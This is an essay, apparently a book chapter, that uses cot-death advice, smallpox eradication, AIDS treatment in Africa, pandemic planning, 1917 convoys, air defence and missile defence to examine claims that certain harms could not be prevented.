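Doctors themselves had recommended that babies sleep face down. Benjamin Spock's hugely popular *Baby and Child Care* advised it from the 1956 edition onwards, mainly because he thought a baby on its back might choke on vomit, but also because he thought sleeping face down would prevent a flattened head. His reasoning was plausible, but nobody had properly checked whether babies who slept this way were more or less likely to die.

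In 2005 Ruth Gilbert and colleagues reviewed the old studies to see when the danger should have become apparent. By 1970, the combined data already showed about three times the risk for babies who slept on their fronts compared with their backs. Parents could always have put babies to sleep on their backs, and Gilbert and colleagues estimated that acting on this evidence might have prevented more than 10,000 deaths in Britain and at least 50,000 across Europe, the United States and Australasia. So the claim that nobody could prevent SIDS was wrong, or at least unjustified, for much of the time that parents were hearing it.

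### Advice without an explanation

Medical societies in the Netherlands began to advise against face-down sleeping for babies in 1988. New studies from Australia, New Zealand and Britain then confirmed the link with cot death, and all three countries had begun campaigns by the end of 1991. American paediatricians recommended in 1992 that babies sleep on their backs or sides, and the Back to Sleep campaign followed in 1994, according to *Campaign History* by NICHD, the American government's child health research institute. In 1996, paediatricians began to prefer the back alone, because babies can easily roll from their sides onto their fronts.

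Nobody knew why the position mattered, and scientists still do not fully agree. A baby lying face down may breathe its own exhaled air, overheat, or find it harder to wake when short of oxygen. Many researchers favour the "triple risk" hypothesis, in which a baby dies only when three things coincide: a hidden vulnerability, a critical stage of development and an outside stress, such as lying face down. If this is right, removing the stress can save a baby even if doctors cannot detect the vulnerability.

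Attempts to prevent SIDS based on theories of its cause had gone badly. For years doctors believed that pauses in breathing came before SIDS, so from the 1970s many families used monitors that sounded an alarm when a baby stopped breathing. SIDS rates did not fall as the monitors spread, and later research found that the pauses did not predict the deaths. Spock's advice also came from a theory about what might kill a baby. Comparing babies who died with babies who lived was a better guide than either theory.

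The advice on sleeping position worked although nobody knew how the position caused deaths, whereas the designers of collapsible steering columns knew how the old ones killed people. But the advice required a large number of past deaths to compare, and a danger that would not change in response to it.

We can check roughly whether the advice had the effect that the studies implied. In American surveys, the share of babies whom parents usually put down on their fronts fell from 70% in 1992 to 24% in 1996. If babies in any other position have a risk *r* and those on their fronts have a risk of 3*r*, the average risk is:

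- in 1992: 0.70 × 3*r* + 0.30 × *r* = 2.40*r*
- in 1996: 0.24 × 3*r* + 0.76 × *r* = 1.48*r*

That is a fall of 38%, about the same as the fall in the recorded SIDS rate over those four years. The close match is partly luck, because side sleeping carries some extra risk and other habits also changed.

The same calculation shows why individual deaths stayed unpredictable. The American SIDS rate in 1992 was about 1.2 deaths per 1,000 births, which makes *r* about 0.5 per 1,000 and the risk for a baby sleeping on its front about 1.5 per 1,000. More than 998 of every 1,000 babies who slept face down would survive. Changing the sleeping position of millions of babies saved thousands of lives, even though position was almost useless for predicting whether a particular baby would die.

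### How far did deaths fall?

The figures below are deaths per 1,000 live births. Those for New Zealand and for England and Wales are approximate.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New Zealand, SIDS | 4 (late 1980s) | 2 (1992) |
| England and Wales, SIDS | 2 (late 1980s) | 0.7 (1992) |
| United States, SIDS | 1.30 (1990) | 0.38 (2020) |
| United States, all sudden unexpected infant deaths | 1.55 (1990) | 0.93 (2020) |

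Cot deaths fell in one country after another following the advice on back sleeping, so an unrelated local change is an unlikely explanation. In Britain they had started to fall before the national campaign, possibly because news of the early research was already spreading. *Effect of sleep position in term healthy newborns* (Priyadarshi, Balachander and Sankar, 2022) reviewed 54 studies, of which 43 were observational, so the evidence for back sleeping is mostly observational. But the fall in national death rates strongly supports the findings of the case-control studies.

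The American figures also show the effect of changes in diagnosis. A death is classed as SIDS when investigators cannot explain it, so the count depends on how they investigate and what they write on the certificate. From the late 1990s, American coroners and medical examiners increasingly recorded such deaths as accidental suffocation or as of unknown cause. The SIDS rate fell by 71% between 1990 and 2020, but the rate for all sudden unexpected infant deaths, which includes deaths recorded in those other ways, fell by only 40%. By these figures, about a third of the apparent fall in SIDS came from relabelling. Most of the real improvement came in the 1990s.

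Progress since then has been slow. The CDC's 2018 report *Vital Signs* put sleep-related deaths at about 3,500 a year. *Awareness Regarding an Infant's Sleep Environment and Safe Sleep Practices* reports 3,700 sudden unexpected infant deaths in 2022, about 1 per 1,000 births, so the American rate may have risen slightly since 2020.

*Nonsupine Sleep Position Among US Infants* (Ding, Peng and colleagues, 2024) reports that a fifth of American mothers still put their babies down on their fronts or sides, despite the advice. A baby who is used to sleeping on its back is at especially high risk if a relative or childminder puts it face down. Babies who sleep on their backs are still at risk from soft bedding, smoking during pregnancy, and falling asleep with a parent on a sofa. Researchers have estimated that about a third of SIDS deaths would not happen if no baby were exposed to smoke in the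 womb, but giving up smoking is much harder than changing a baby's sleeping position.

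## Could epidemics be stopped and AIDS treated in poor countries?

Epidemics cross borders, so a failure in one country can undo the work of its neighbours. This makes them harder to deal with than catheter infections or cot deaths, which a hospital or parents can act to prevent on their own. In the twentieth century many experts doubted that countries with few doctors and bad roads could get rid of smallpox, and some later doubted that they could treat AIDS. In 2011 British officials claimed that their own country, though rich, could not stop an influenza pandemic.

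### Doubts about eradicating smallpox

Smallpox killed up to a third of the people who caught it and left many survivors scarred or blind. In 1967 there were 10 to 15 million cases, and health authorities heard about fewer than 5% of them, according to *Donald Ainslie (D. A.) Henderson, MD, MPH (1928–2016) Smallpox Eradication* (2017), an obituary of the American doctor who led the campaign against the disease. There was no effective treatment, but doctors had been vaccinating people since Edward Jenner's work in the 1790s.

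The microbiologist René Dubos explained his doubts about eradicating any disease in *Man Adapting* (1965). *Development of the Global Smallpox Eradication Programme, 1958-1966*, a chapter of the official history published by the World Health Organization (WHO), reprints a long extract. Dubos thought the enormous effort would "probably make the attempt economically and humanly unwise", even if eradication was possible. He also thought human nature would defeat it. In most of the world, he wrote, people would rather buy a smallpox vaccination certificate than be vaccinated, and would always find a doctor willing to sell one. He predicted that eradication programmes, like all social utopias, "will eventually become a curiosity item on library shelves".

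*The Intensified Smallpox Eradication Programme, 1967-1980*, another chapter of the same history, describes the more practical objections of Marcolino Candau, who ran the WHO from 1953 to 1973. He believed that no country could get rid of smallpox until it had much stronger basic health services. A WHO expert committee had implied in 1964 that everyone would need vaccinating, but governments had little or no contact with some tribes in the Amazon. With the WHO's malaria campaign already in trouble, he also feared that a second failure would ruin the organization's reputation, and that the smallpox programme would draw money away from ordinary health care. Someone could accept these last two points, which are about priorities, and still believe that eradication would work.

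Dubos published his prediction under his own name, but the evidence of Candau's doubts is weaker. The official history reports that he expressed them privately, but one of its co-authors was Donald Henderson, who led the campaign and often clashed with the WHO's senior staff. In *Smallpox*, a 2008 interview with the WHO's *Bulletin*, Henderson said that Candau had asked for an American to run the programme so that the United States would share the blame when it failed. The historians Bhattacharya and Campani (2020) note in *Re-assessing the Foundations* that Henderson's deputy and successor, Isao Arita, remembered Candau defending the goal at a board meeting in 1966. Both accounts could be true, since officials sometimes publicly defend goals they privately doubt. A letter of July 1966 from the WHO's regional director for South-East Asia is firmer evidence of doubt within the WHO. He wrote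 that his region was unlikely to eradicate smallpox in the near future because its health services were weak and its countries poor.

The WHO's member states rejected smallpox eradication as unrealistic in 1955. Three years later the Soviet deputy health minister, Viktor Zhdanov, proposed it again, pointing out that his own country had stopped the disease from spreading in 1936. The members agreed, but for years they gave the programme less than 1% of the money the WHO controlled. In May 1966 they passed a budget that included $2.4 million for smallpox, with 60 votes, two more than it needed.

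### How to stop smallpox without vaccinating everyone

The traditional approach to smallpox was to vaccinate as many people as possible. The WHO aimed for 80% of the population because its planners thought that was achievable, not because they had calculated that it would stop the virus. In a region of 12 million people, that would still leave 2.4 million unvaccinated, and smallpox could keep circulating among them.

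The programme's plan of 1966 added *surveillance and containment*, which later became known as *ring vaccination*. It worked roughly like this:

1. Every clinic and hospital sent in a report each week, even if it had seen no smallpox.
2. When a case appeared, a small team went to the place, confirmed the diagnosis and asked where the patient had caught the disease.
3. The team isolated the patient.
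4. It vaccinated the patient's household and other close contacts, and then the people living nearby.
5. While doing this it searched for further cases, and repeated the process around each one.

Teams aimed to surround each patient with people who could not catch the disease. This could work because smallpox was unusually easy to trace. Infected people did not pass it on until they had a rash, which villagers could recognise as easily as doctors. It usually spread only to people in close contact with a patient, and 10 to 14 days passed between one round of cases and the next. J. M. Lane, an American epidemiologist, notes that six or even eight weeks often went by between the first and last cases in a single family compound. The disease also did not persist in animals, so it could not return from them later.

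The smallpox vaccine was also unusually good. One dose protected people for ten years or more, and the freeze-dried form stayed effective for a month at 37°C. Polio infections are harder to trace because only about one in 200 infected children is paralysed, so a team that vaccinates around the paralysed child has probably missed most of the children who are spreading the virus.

The method had an early, unplanned trial in eastern Nigeria. In December 1966 William Foege, an American doctor working there, found several outbreaks but had little vaccine or transport, so his team vaccinated only in the areas where people were falling ill. By June 1967 the outbreaks had almost stopped, although the team had vaccinated only about 750,000 of the region's 12 million people, or 6%. Many of the rest were probably already immune from earlier vaccination or from having had the disease, so ring vaccination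 was not the only reason the outbreaks declined. Still, the trial showed that vaccinators did not have to reach everyone, contrary to what the 1964 committee had supposed.

None of this required a scientific breakthrough. Health officials in Leicester, England, had long controlled outbreaks by finding cases quickly and isolating them, and Zhdanov had mentioned their system in 1958.

### From 31 countries to none

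In 1967 smallpox was spreading continuously in 31 countries. *Lessons from the eradication of smallpox* (Henderson and Klepac, 2013) reports that western Africa had some of the world's highest rates of smallpox and its weakest health services, yet made progress that "stunned everyone". The region had its last case in May 1970, so Candau was wrong to believe that strong health services had to come first.

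Better vaccine mattered at least as much as the new strategy of surveillance and containment. When the programme began testing vaccines in 1967, perhaps 80% or more were seriously substandard. By 1973 all passed. A new two-pronged needle used a quarter of the usual dose, and a vaccinator could learn to use it in 15 minutes. Kenya, Uganda, Tanzania and Malawi eliminated smallpox with good vaccine before they had set up surveillance and containment.

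By 1973 only India, Pakistan, Bangladesh, Nepal and Ethiopia still had smallpox. India's clinics reported cases too late or not at all, so health workers began searching the country village by village, and eventually house by house. They showed people a photograph of a child with the disease and asked if they had seen anything like it. Children between 8 and 12 were the best informants. One Indian state had been reporting about 500 cases a week until a search found 10,000. The figures looked disastrous, but the teams now knew where to go, and India had its last case in 1975. On 26 October 1977 health workers found the world's last natural case in Merca, Somalia.

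Bhattacharya (2008), in *The World Health Organization and global smallpox eradication*, warns against crediting eradication to a few clever managers in Geneva. Local staff constantly adapted the plans, and WHO officials disagreed among themselves throughout. Teams in South Asia also sometimes vaccinated people by force, which celebratory accounts tend to leave out. Of the 59 countries where smallpox was endemic in 1959, almost half had stopped it before the better-funded programme began in 1967.

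Dubos was also wrong about the expense. International donors spent about $98 million between 1967 and 1979, twice the original estimate. But the United States alone had been spending almost $150 million a year on routine smallpox vaccination, which it could now stop.

He was right that eradication is usually a bad bet. Smallpox was the fifth disease people tried to eradicate and the first they succeeded in eradicating. Henderson wrote in *Eradication* that the campaign succeeded "by only the narrowest of margins", and in 1980 he told a conference that no other disease was then a suitable candidate. In *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems*, Cohen (2019) reviewed 118 publications on smallpox for lessons about malaria. He thought the management lessons might carry over, such as sending resources where the disease is still spreading, but warned that malaria has no comparable vaccine.

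### Could African patients take AIDS drugs on time?

HIV lacks the features that made smallpox easy to contain. People can carry and spread it for years without knowing, there is still no vaccine, and nobody recovers from it naturally. Antiretroviral drugs stop the virus from copying itself but do not clear it from the body, so patients have to take them for life. If they miss too many doses, the virus can become resistant.

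By 2001, antiretroviral drugs had sharply reduced AIDS deaths in rich countries. That June, Andrew Natsios, the head of the US Agency for International Development (USAID), argued against spending much of a new global AIDS fund on the drugs in Africa. He told the Boston Globe that many Africans "have never seen a clock or a watch their entire lives" and said they therefore could not take pills at set times. He also told Congress that Africa lacked the doctors and roads to deliver the drugs.

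The remark about clocks was insulting, but people who knew African health care well also worried about how treatment would work. In the same year, Anthony Harries and colleagues, who had worked in Malawi, warned in The Lancet of "antiretroviral anarchy", in which patients would take drugs haphazardly and spread resistant strains. They proposed organising HIV treatment as strictly as Malawi already organised tuberculosis treatment.

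There was already some evidence against Natsios's claim. Paul Farmer and colleagues at the charity Partners In Health were treating about 60 AIDS patients in rural Haiti, where community health workers visited patients and watched them take their pills. Médecins Sans Frontières had just started treating patients in Khayelitsha, a poor township outside Cape Town. These projects showed that treatment was possible despite poverty, though they were too small to show that it would work across whole countries.

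Researchers soon measured how well African patients kept to their treatment. Catherine Orrell and colleagues followed 289 patients in Cape Town and found in 2003 that the typical patient took about 93% of the prescribed doses. In 2006 Edward Mills and colleagues combined 58 studies and estimated that 77% of patients in sub-Saharan Africa took their drugs reliably, compared with 55% in North America.

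That comparison somewhat overstates how well the African programmes did. Their early patients were often highly motivated, many studies relied on patients' own reports, and the figures could leave out people who stopped coming to the clinic. Sydney Rosen and colleagues estimated in 2007 that African programmes had kept only about 60% of their patients after two years. Some of the others had died or moved to another clinic. Keeping patients in care was a real problem, but a lack of clocks had little to do with it.

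Governments simplified treatment to cope with the shortage of doctors. Malawi gave most patients the same combination of drugs in a single pill, and let nurses and clinical officers (health workers with less training than a doctor) run much of the treatment. The DART trial in Uganda and Zimbabwe tested whether patients also needed the routine laboratory checks that were standard in rich countries. After five years, 90% of patients who had the checks were alive, compared with 87% of those whom doctors and nurses monitored mainly by their symptoms. A country without enough laboratories could therefore still save most of its patients.

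About 50,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa were on treatment in 2002. By the end of 2024 there were more than 20 million, out of 31.6 million worldwide, according to UNAIDS, the United Nations AIDS programme. It estimates that AIDS deaths fell from 2.1 million in 2004 to 630,000 in 2024.

Local records link some of this fall to the drugs. Jacob Bor and colleagues found that in one part of rural KwaZulu-Natal, South Africa, adult life expectancy rose from 49 years in 2003 to more than 60 in 2011, after clinics began offering treatment. Eran Bendavid and colleagues compared African countries that received large amounts of American AIDS money with others that did not. They estimated in 2012 that the US programme, PEPFAR, had prevented about 740,000 adult deaths in nine countries by 2008. The US government now credits it with saving about 26 million lives. That figure comes from modelling, but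 even a far smaller one would refute the claim that treatment in Africa was unworkable.

### Was treatment the best use of the money?

Elliot Marseille, Paul Hofmann and James Kahn argued in The Lancet in May 2002 that most new money for fighting AIDS in Africa should go to prevention before treatment. They calculated that prevention, such as promoting condoms and making blood transfusions safe, was at least 28 times as cost-effective as drug treatment. They did not deny that the drugs could work in Africa, but they thought that spending money on treatment first would lead to deaths that prevention could have averted.

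The success of treatment does not refute this argument, and neither do cheaper drugs by themselves. A year's drugs for one patient cost $10,000 to $15,000 in 2000. The Indian company Cipla offered them to Médecins Sans Frontières for $350 in February 2001, and by 2023 the Global Fund was paying less than $45 for a better combination. But even if the whole cost of treatment, including staff and clinics, had fallen by 90% and everything else in the calculation had stayed the same, prevention would still have been nearly three times as cost-effective as treatment.

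In 2011, a large trial called HPTN 052 showed that early treatment made people with HIV 96% less likely to infect their partners. Treatment therefore also prevented infections, so the 2002 comparison had left out much of its benefit.

The budget was not fixed either. In 2003 President George W. Bush asked Congress for $15 billion over five years for PEPFAR, far more than anyone had been spending. The prospect of saving people who were already dying moved politicians and voters, who probably would not have given as much for condoms alone. An economist could still object that the same money would have saved more lives if spent on something else, such as childhood vaccines. That may be true, and adherence studies can't show whether it is. Marseille and his co-authors had a good argument about how to divide a fixed sum, but the sum grew partly because donors could pay for treatment.

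Experts had made both kinds of claim about *multidrug-resistant tuberculosis*, which the two main tuberculosis drugs cannot cure. In the 1990s the WHO advised that treating it in poor countries was too expensive and would distract from treating ordinary tuberculosis. Partners In Health nevertheless began treating patients in the slums of northern Lima, Peru, in 1996. In 2003 Carole Mitnick and colleagues reported on the first 75, most of whom had strains resistant to many drugs. At least 55 of them (73%) were probably cured, and most never had to stay in hospital. Here too, high prices had made treatment look hopeless, and they had stayed high partly because nobody was buying the drugs for poor countries. Once the WHO and its partners began buying in bulk, the prices of some of the drugs fell by more than 90%.

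People with HIV need treatment for life, whereas smallpox vaccination could stop once the disease was eradicated. In January 2025 the new US administration froze foreign aid and then dismantled USAID, which had delivered much of PEPFAR's work. It soon issued a waiver for life-saving treatment, but clinics closed, health workers lost their jobs and many prevention services stopped. UNAIDS estimated that year that a complete and permanent end to PEPFAR's support would lead to 4 million extra AIDS deaths by 2029. Support did not end completely in 2025, and in September the administration said it would keep paying for drugs and frontline staff for the time being while shifting the cost to recipient countries. Like the rise in central-line infections during the pandemic, the disruption shows that when people stop paying for a measure, it can fail quickly even after working for twenty years.

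### Britain's plan for a virus it could not stop

The *UK Influenza Pandemic Preparedness Strategy 2011* said that it would not be possible to halt the spread of a new pandemic influenza virus, and that trying to do so would be "a waste of public health resources and capacity". It added that local measures to slow the virus "cannot be relied on as a way to 'buy time'". The strategy ruled out containment but not mitigation, since it planned to reduce the harm with antiviral drugs, hospital care and eventually a vaccine.

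The view that an influenza epidemic could not be stopped was mainstream. People with flu can infect others before they feel ill, and each round of cases follows the last by only about three days. In 2009 British officials tried to contain swine flu by tracing contacts and giving them antiviral drugs, but it spread anyway. In 2019 the WHO still advised against tracing contacts or closing borders in a flu pandemic.

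COVID-19, however, comes from a coronavirus, like SARS, which infected about 8,000 people in 2003 before health workers stopped it by isolating patients and tracing their contacts. SARS was easier to stop than influenza because patients were most infectious when they were already very ill. COVID-19 fell between the two, since people could spread it without symptoms, but the original strain took about five days to pass from one person to the next.

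Because the plan did not call for containment, Britain had built little capacity for it. In mid-February 2020 the government's scientific advisers recorded that Public Health England could cope with only five new cases a week, which meant isolating about 800 contacts. Officials stopped tracing contacts in the general population on 12 March. By then they probably could not have kept up. Genetic studies later found that travellers had brought the virus into Britain more than a thousand times, mostly from Spain, France and Italy.

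The UK Covid-19 Inquiry published its first main report in July 2024. It found that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The UK's 2011 strategy was outdated and inflexible, and it covered how to cope with a pandemic's effects but hardly at all how to prevent them. When COVID-19 arrived, ministers more or less abandoned the strategy and turned to a national lockdown, a far more drastic measure that nobody had properly planned for.

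In its second main report, in November 2025, the Inquiry described the response of all four UK governments as "too little, too late" and called February 2020 a lost month. It accepted that they had no choice by the time they ordered a lockdown on 23 March, but concluded that they might have avoided one with earlier, milder measures, such as isolating people with symptoms and their households. It also cited modelling that a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England, or 48% of those in the first wave. That estimate depends on assumptions about how people would have behaved.

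The Inquiry also criticised slow decisions, a chaotic culture in Downing Street and a failure to learn from earlier exercises, so one sentence in a plan was not solely to blame. But officials who believed containment was futile had no reason to prepare for it, which helped make the claim true. The American nuclear industry had done much the same when it assumed that cores would not melt.

### Places that kept the virus out

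Some places did contain the virus. Taiwan began inspecting passengers from Wuhan on 31 December 2019, and its quarantine, contact tracing and masks worked well enough that it needed no national lockdown in 2020. New Zealand closed its border to most foreigners on 19 March 2020, locked down for several weeks and had eliminated the virus by June. In Australia, the virus spread from quarantine hotels into Melbourne, where about 800 people died, but the country then reduced cases to almost zero.

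| | Recorded COVID-19 deaths by the end of 2020 | Deaths per million people |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 7 | 0.3 |
| New Zealand | 25 | 5 |
| Australia | 909 | 35 |
| United Kingdom | about 75,000 | about 1,100 |

All three are islands, and New Zealand is a remote one. Britain could not simply have copied them, because it has far more visitors and the virus was spreading widely there before anyone noticed. But the gap is so large that geography alone probably doesn't explain it, which suggests the measures helped. Australia's experience in Melbourne also shows that containment could still succeed after a large outbreak.

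The restrictions caused great hardship, though it fell on different people. New Zealand's tourist industry collapsed, and thousands of citizens abroad had to enter a lottery for places in quarantine. In 2022 a court ruled that the system had unjustifiably infringed some of these citizens' right to return. Melbourne spent 262 days in lockdown over two years. But people inside these countries lived fairly normally much of the time. Taiwan's economy grew by about 3% in 2020, while Britain's shrank by about 10%.

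Containment later failed because the virus changed. If each infected person would infect *R* others when nobody takes precautions, then people have to block this share of infections to make an outbreak shrink:

1 − 1/*R*

The original virus had an *R* of roughly 2.5, so blocking 60% of infections was enough. The Delta variant, which spread around the world in 2021, had an *R* of about 5, so the share rose to 80%. Omicron followed at the end of that year. It spread faster still and could often infect people who were already immune to earlier strains. Quarantine and tracing that had worked well against the first strain were no longer enough. New Zealand's government gave up on elimination in October 2021, after Delta had been spreading in Auckland for seven weeks, and Taiwan gave up in 2022.

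By then, treatment and prevention had also improved greatly. In June 2020, British researchers found that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths by about a third among patients on ventilators. Vaccines followed at the end of the year. Suppose an infection kills 8 in every 1,000 people infected before vaccination and 1 in 1,000 afterwards. A country that holds off the virus until everyone is vaccinated prevents seven out of eight deaths, even if everyone then catches it. When Omicron spread through New Zealand in early 2022, more than 90% of people over 12 had already received two doses. By mid-2023, the country had recorded roughly 600 COVID-19 deaths per million people, compared with more than 3,000 in Britain.

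The benefit of a delay depends on how people use the time. Hong Kong also kept the virus largely under control for two years, and only about 200 people had died of it by the end of 2021. But most residents over 80 were unvaccinated when Omicron arrived, and more than 9,000 people died in the next few months. The officials' 2011 claim that nobody could rely on gaining time did not hold for COVID-19. Several governments did delay the spread, and those that used the time to vaccinate their oldest citizens kept most of the benefit after containment ended.

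## What happened when the threat could respond to the defence?

The coronavirus got past quarantine through unplanned mutation, but a submarine captain or a missile designer can study a defence and look for its weak point, as a misaligned AI might. People have often argued that defending against such opponents is useless because they will find a way through or do the same harm elsewhere.

### Submarines in 1917

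In February 1917 German submarines began sinking merchant ships around Britain without warning, to cut off the country's food and supplies. In April they sank about 860,000 tons of shipping, and roughly one in four ocean-going ships that left Britain did not come back.

That month the American admiral William Sims met Admiral John Jellicoe, the professional head of the Royal Navy, in London. In his memoir *The Victory at Sea* (1920), Sims recalled asking whether there was any solution. "Absolutely none that we can see now," Jellicoe answered. Sims published this three years later and may not have remembered the exact words, but he had told Washington much the same on 19 April, writing that the Allies "are not now, effectively meeting the situation" (Sims, 1917, *Rear Admiral William S. Sims to Secretary of the Navy Josephus Daniels*).

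Merchant ships had sailed in convoys, groups escorted by warships, during the Napoleonic Wars, and Sims later testified that this was the first remedy he thought of. The Admiralty, which ran the navy, had advised against convoys in January 1917, arguing that a larger group gave a submarine a better chance of a successful attack. In April its officials told Sims that the area was too large and that they did not have enough escorts. Merchant captains doubted that they could keep formation and mostly asked for guns, but Sims thought they could learn with a little practice.

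The Admiralty preferred to scatter ships across about six approaches to Britain. It had sometimes found one approach free of submarines and sent more ships that way, but the Germans always noticed.

Jellicoe was wrong even about the means he had at the time. The shortage of escorts was partly a counting error, because the Admiralty's published figure of about 2,500 arrivals a week included every small coastal vessel. Reginald Henderson, a junior officer, found that only about 20 ocean-going ships arrived each day. The navy was also already escorting coal ships to France and losing only about 0.2% of them.

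### Why a group is harder to find

Simple arithmetic shows why convoys worked. Suppose a submarine can see a ship 10 miles away in any direction, and ships cross a stretch of sea 200 miles wide. A ship on a random course has a 20 in 200, or 10%, chance of passing within sight. If 20 ships cross separately, the submarine will see two of them on average, usually at different times, and can attack each in turn.

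If the 20 ships sail in a group two miles across, the submarine will see them when the group's centre passes within 11 miles. The chance of that is 22 in 200, or 11%, so about nine times out of ten the submarine will miss all 20 ships.

On average the submarine still sees about as many ships as before, since 11% of 20 is 2.2. But it sees them all at once, and can attack only a few before the rest have passed or the escorts force it to dive. If it sinks half of the lone ships it sees, but two ships from any convoy it sees, the average losses are:

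- 20 ships sailing alone: 2 × 0.5 = 1 ship
- 20 ships in a convoy: 0.11 × 2 = 0.22 ships

That is a fall of 78%, without counting any submarines the escorts sink. The Admiralty was right that a convoy offers more targets, but a submarine could not attack most of them.

Convoys also meant that escorts no longer had to hunt for submarines across a whole ocean, because the submarines had to come to them. And the navy could steer 20 ships away from danger with one message, whereas Sims had described how hard it was to keep scattered ships supplied with new codes and instructions.

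The first trial convoy sailed in May 1917. By the first half of 1918, submarines were sinking about 300,000 tons a month, roughly a third of the April 1917 figure. Minefields, aircraft and American destroyers also contributed to the fall, so comparing ships that sailed in the same period is a better test of whether convoys worked. Submarines sank fewer than 1% of the ships in ocean convoys, while ships sailing alone were several times as likely to be lost.

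The Germans adapted by attacking ships leaving Britain, which at first still sailed alone, and then by moving closer to the coast. The British navy extended convoys to outgoing ships in August 1917 and later to much of the coastal traffic. Some of the losses shifted to these ships, but total losses still fell.

In the Second World War, German submarines hunted in "wolf packs". The first submarine to find a convoy radioed others to join it, and together they could sink many more ships than one could. This removed much of the convoys' advantage calculated above, and Allied losses were severe until the spring of 1943. Long-range aircraft, better radar and codebreaking then enabled the Allies to defeat the submarines. Germany lost about 40 in May 1943 and withdrew most of the rest from the North Atlantic. Convoys remained useful throughout, but the Allies had to keep improving them.

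### Would the bomber always get through?

Between the world wars, many people expected air raids to destroy whole cities. Stanley Baldwin, a senior minister who had twice been prime minister, warned in a parliamentary debate on disarmament that "the bomber will always get through" (Baldwin, 1932, *A Fear for the Future*).

He argued that to protect a town, defenders would have to patrol tens or hundreds of cubic miles of air. If cloud filled 100 cubic miles, he said, no practical number of fighters would have much chance of catching a few aircraft passing through. He added that no expert in Europe would say it could be done. He concluded that the only defence was to kill more women and children, more quickly, than the enemy did.

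Baldwin also expected attackers to get round any treaty. If governments limited the size of aircraft, scientists would make smaller, more powerful bombs, and if they abolished air forces, someone could turn airliners into bombers. He still thought some precautions were worthwhile, and told Parliament that Britain was already taking some and that failing to do so would have been criminal negligence.

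Baldwin's argument about interception assumed that pilots would have to search the sky for raiders. It was reasonable in 1932, when defenders had little warning of a raid. In February 1935 British researchers showed that they could detect an aircraft miles away by the radio waves it reflected. By 1940 a chain of radar stations could often detect high-flying aircraft about 100 miles away. Controllers combined the radar readings with reports from observers on the ground and directed fighters to the raiders by radio, so pilots had much less searching to do.

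In March 1936, when Baldwin was prime minister again, an MP asked him whether anything had disproved his claim. According to the official record, UK Parliament's *air defence*, he mentioned "valuable progress" but declined to give details; radar was still secret.

In the Battle of Britain in 1940, most German bombers still reached their targets. But an air force that drops ordinary bombs has to come back again and again. If it loses 10% of its aircraft on every raid and cannot replace them, then after ten raids it has this share left:

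0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%

So the defenders could defeat a campaign even if they failed to stop most of the bombers on any one day. Between July and October, Germany lost more than 1,700 aircraft, while Britain lost about 1,000 fighters. Germany gave up large daylight raids.

The German air force then bombed at night, when fighter pilots could rarely find their targets even with help from the ground. On 14 November 1940 about 500 bombers attacked Coventry and killed more than 500 people, and the defenders shot down hardly any of the planes. By the spring of 1941, radar sets small enough to fit in a fighter were helping pilots shoot down more bombers at night, but most still got through. The worst of the raids ended that May mainly because Hitler was moving his aircraft east to attack the Soviet Union.

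### 600,000 expected deaths

Baldwin had also predicted that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. In 1937 British planners made a more precise forecast. They expected Germany to drop about 600 tons of bombs a day for 60 days, with 50 people killed or injured per ton:

600 × 60 × 50 = 1,800,000 casualties

The planners expected about a third of these people, or 600,000, to die. Bombs and missiles killed about 60,000 civilians in Britain during the whole war. That is about one death per ton, compared with a forecast of nearly 17.

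Much of the gap of 540,000 deaths came from a bad forecast rather than from the defences. The figure of 50 casualties per ton was based on a few First World War raids, some of which had caught people in the open, and Germany dropped its bombs more slowly than the planners expected.

Shelters and evacuation saved some lives, though it is hard to say how many. A survey in November 1940 found that about 40% of Londoners were spending the night in shelters, most of them in small ones at home. The steel shelters that families half-buried in their gardens protected them from blast and flying debris, but not from a direct hit. A group of psychiatrists had also forecast three to four million cases of panic and other mental breakdown, but this did not happen.

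Raids on Germany were much deadlier. In July 1943 British crews approaching Hamburg dropped bundles of foil strips, which filled German radar screens with false echoes. The raids on the city that week killed roughly 37,000 people. The foil was cheap, but the Germans had to change their equipment and tactics to cope with it. Two years later an American aircraft destroyed most of Hiroshima with one bomb. Shooting down one bomber in ten can wear down a conventional air force, but it does little to protect a city if any of the other nine carries a nuclear weapon.

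### Why nuclear missiles are so hard to stop

For decades many scientists have argued that no defence could reliably stop a determined attack with nuclear missiles. The physicists Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin, who had both worked on nuclear weapons, explained in *Scientific American* in 1968 how an attacker could defeat an expensive defence with cheap decoys. In 1983 President Ronald Reagan asked scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The research programme that followed, the Strategic Defense Initiative, never produced such a defence.

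The American Physical Society reviewed the problem again in *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025). It found that the United States had spent more than $400 billion on missile defence since 1957 but still had no system proven effective against a realistic attack by intercontinental missiles. The study group considered only a North Korean launch of either one missile or ten in quick succession, and left out the much larger Russian and Chinese forces. Even so, it judged American defences weak and likely to remain so for 15 years.

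A North Korean missile would take about 40 minutes to reach Boston. The defenders have a different problem in each part of the flight:

- **Boost phase (3 to 5 minutes):** The burning rocket is easy to see, but an interceptor based on land, at sea or on an aircraft usually has to start within about 500 km and launch in under a minute. Interceptors in orbit could get closer, but they circle the Earth, so it would take hundreds or thousands to keep one within range of a single launch site.
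- **Midcourse phase (20 to 30 minutes):** In space there is no air to slow light objects down, so a thin metal-coated balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead. The attacker can release many balloons and hide the warhead inside one of them.
- **Terminal phase (under a minute):** The atmosphere strips away the balloons, but only about ten seconds before the warhead explodes. Interceptors have to be close by, so they can protect only a small area.

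The existing American system, Ground-based Midcourse Defense, has 44 interceptors that cost about $70 million each. Its operators would fire four or five at every object that might be a warhead, so they could target at most 11 objects. One missile carrying a dozen convincing decoy balloons could use up all of the interceptors.

The odds are poor even without decoys. The system has hit its target in a little over half of its intercept tests. Suppose each interceptor has a 50% chance of success, the failures are unrelated, and the operators fire four at each of ten warheads. The chance of stopping one warhead is then:

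1 − 0.5⁴ ≈ 94%

If a defence has an independent 93.75% chance of stopping each of ten warheads, its chance of stopping all ten is 0.9375¹⁰, or about 52%. At least one would get through almost half the time, and a single warhead could kill a million people in a large city. The American Physical Society points out that extra interceptors do not help if they share a design flaw or all home in on the wrong object.

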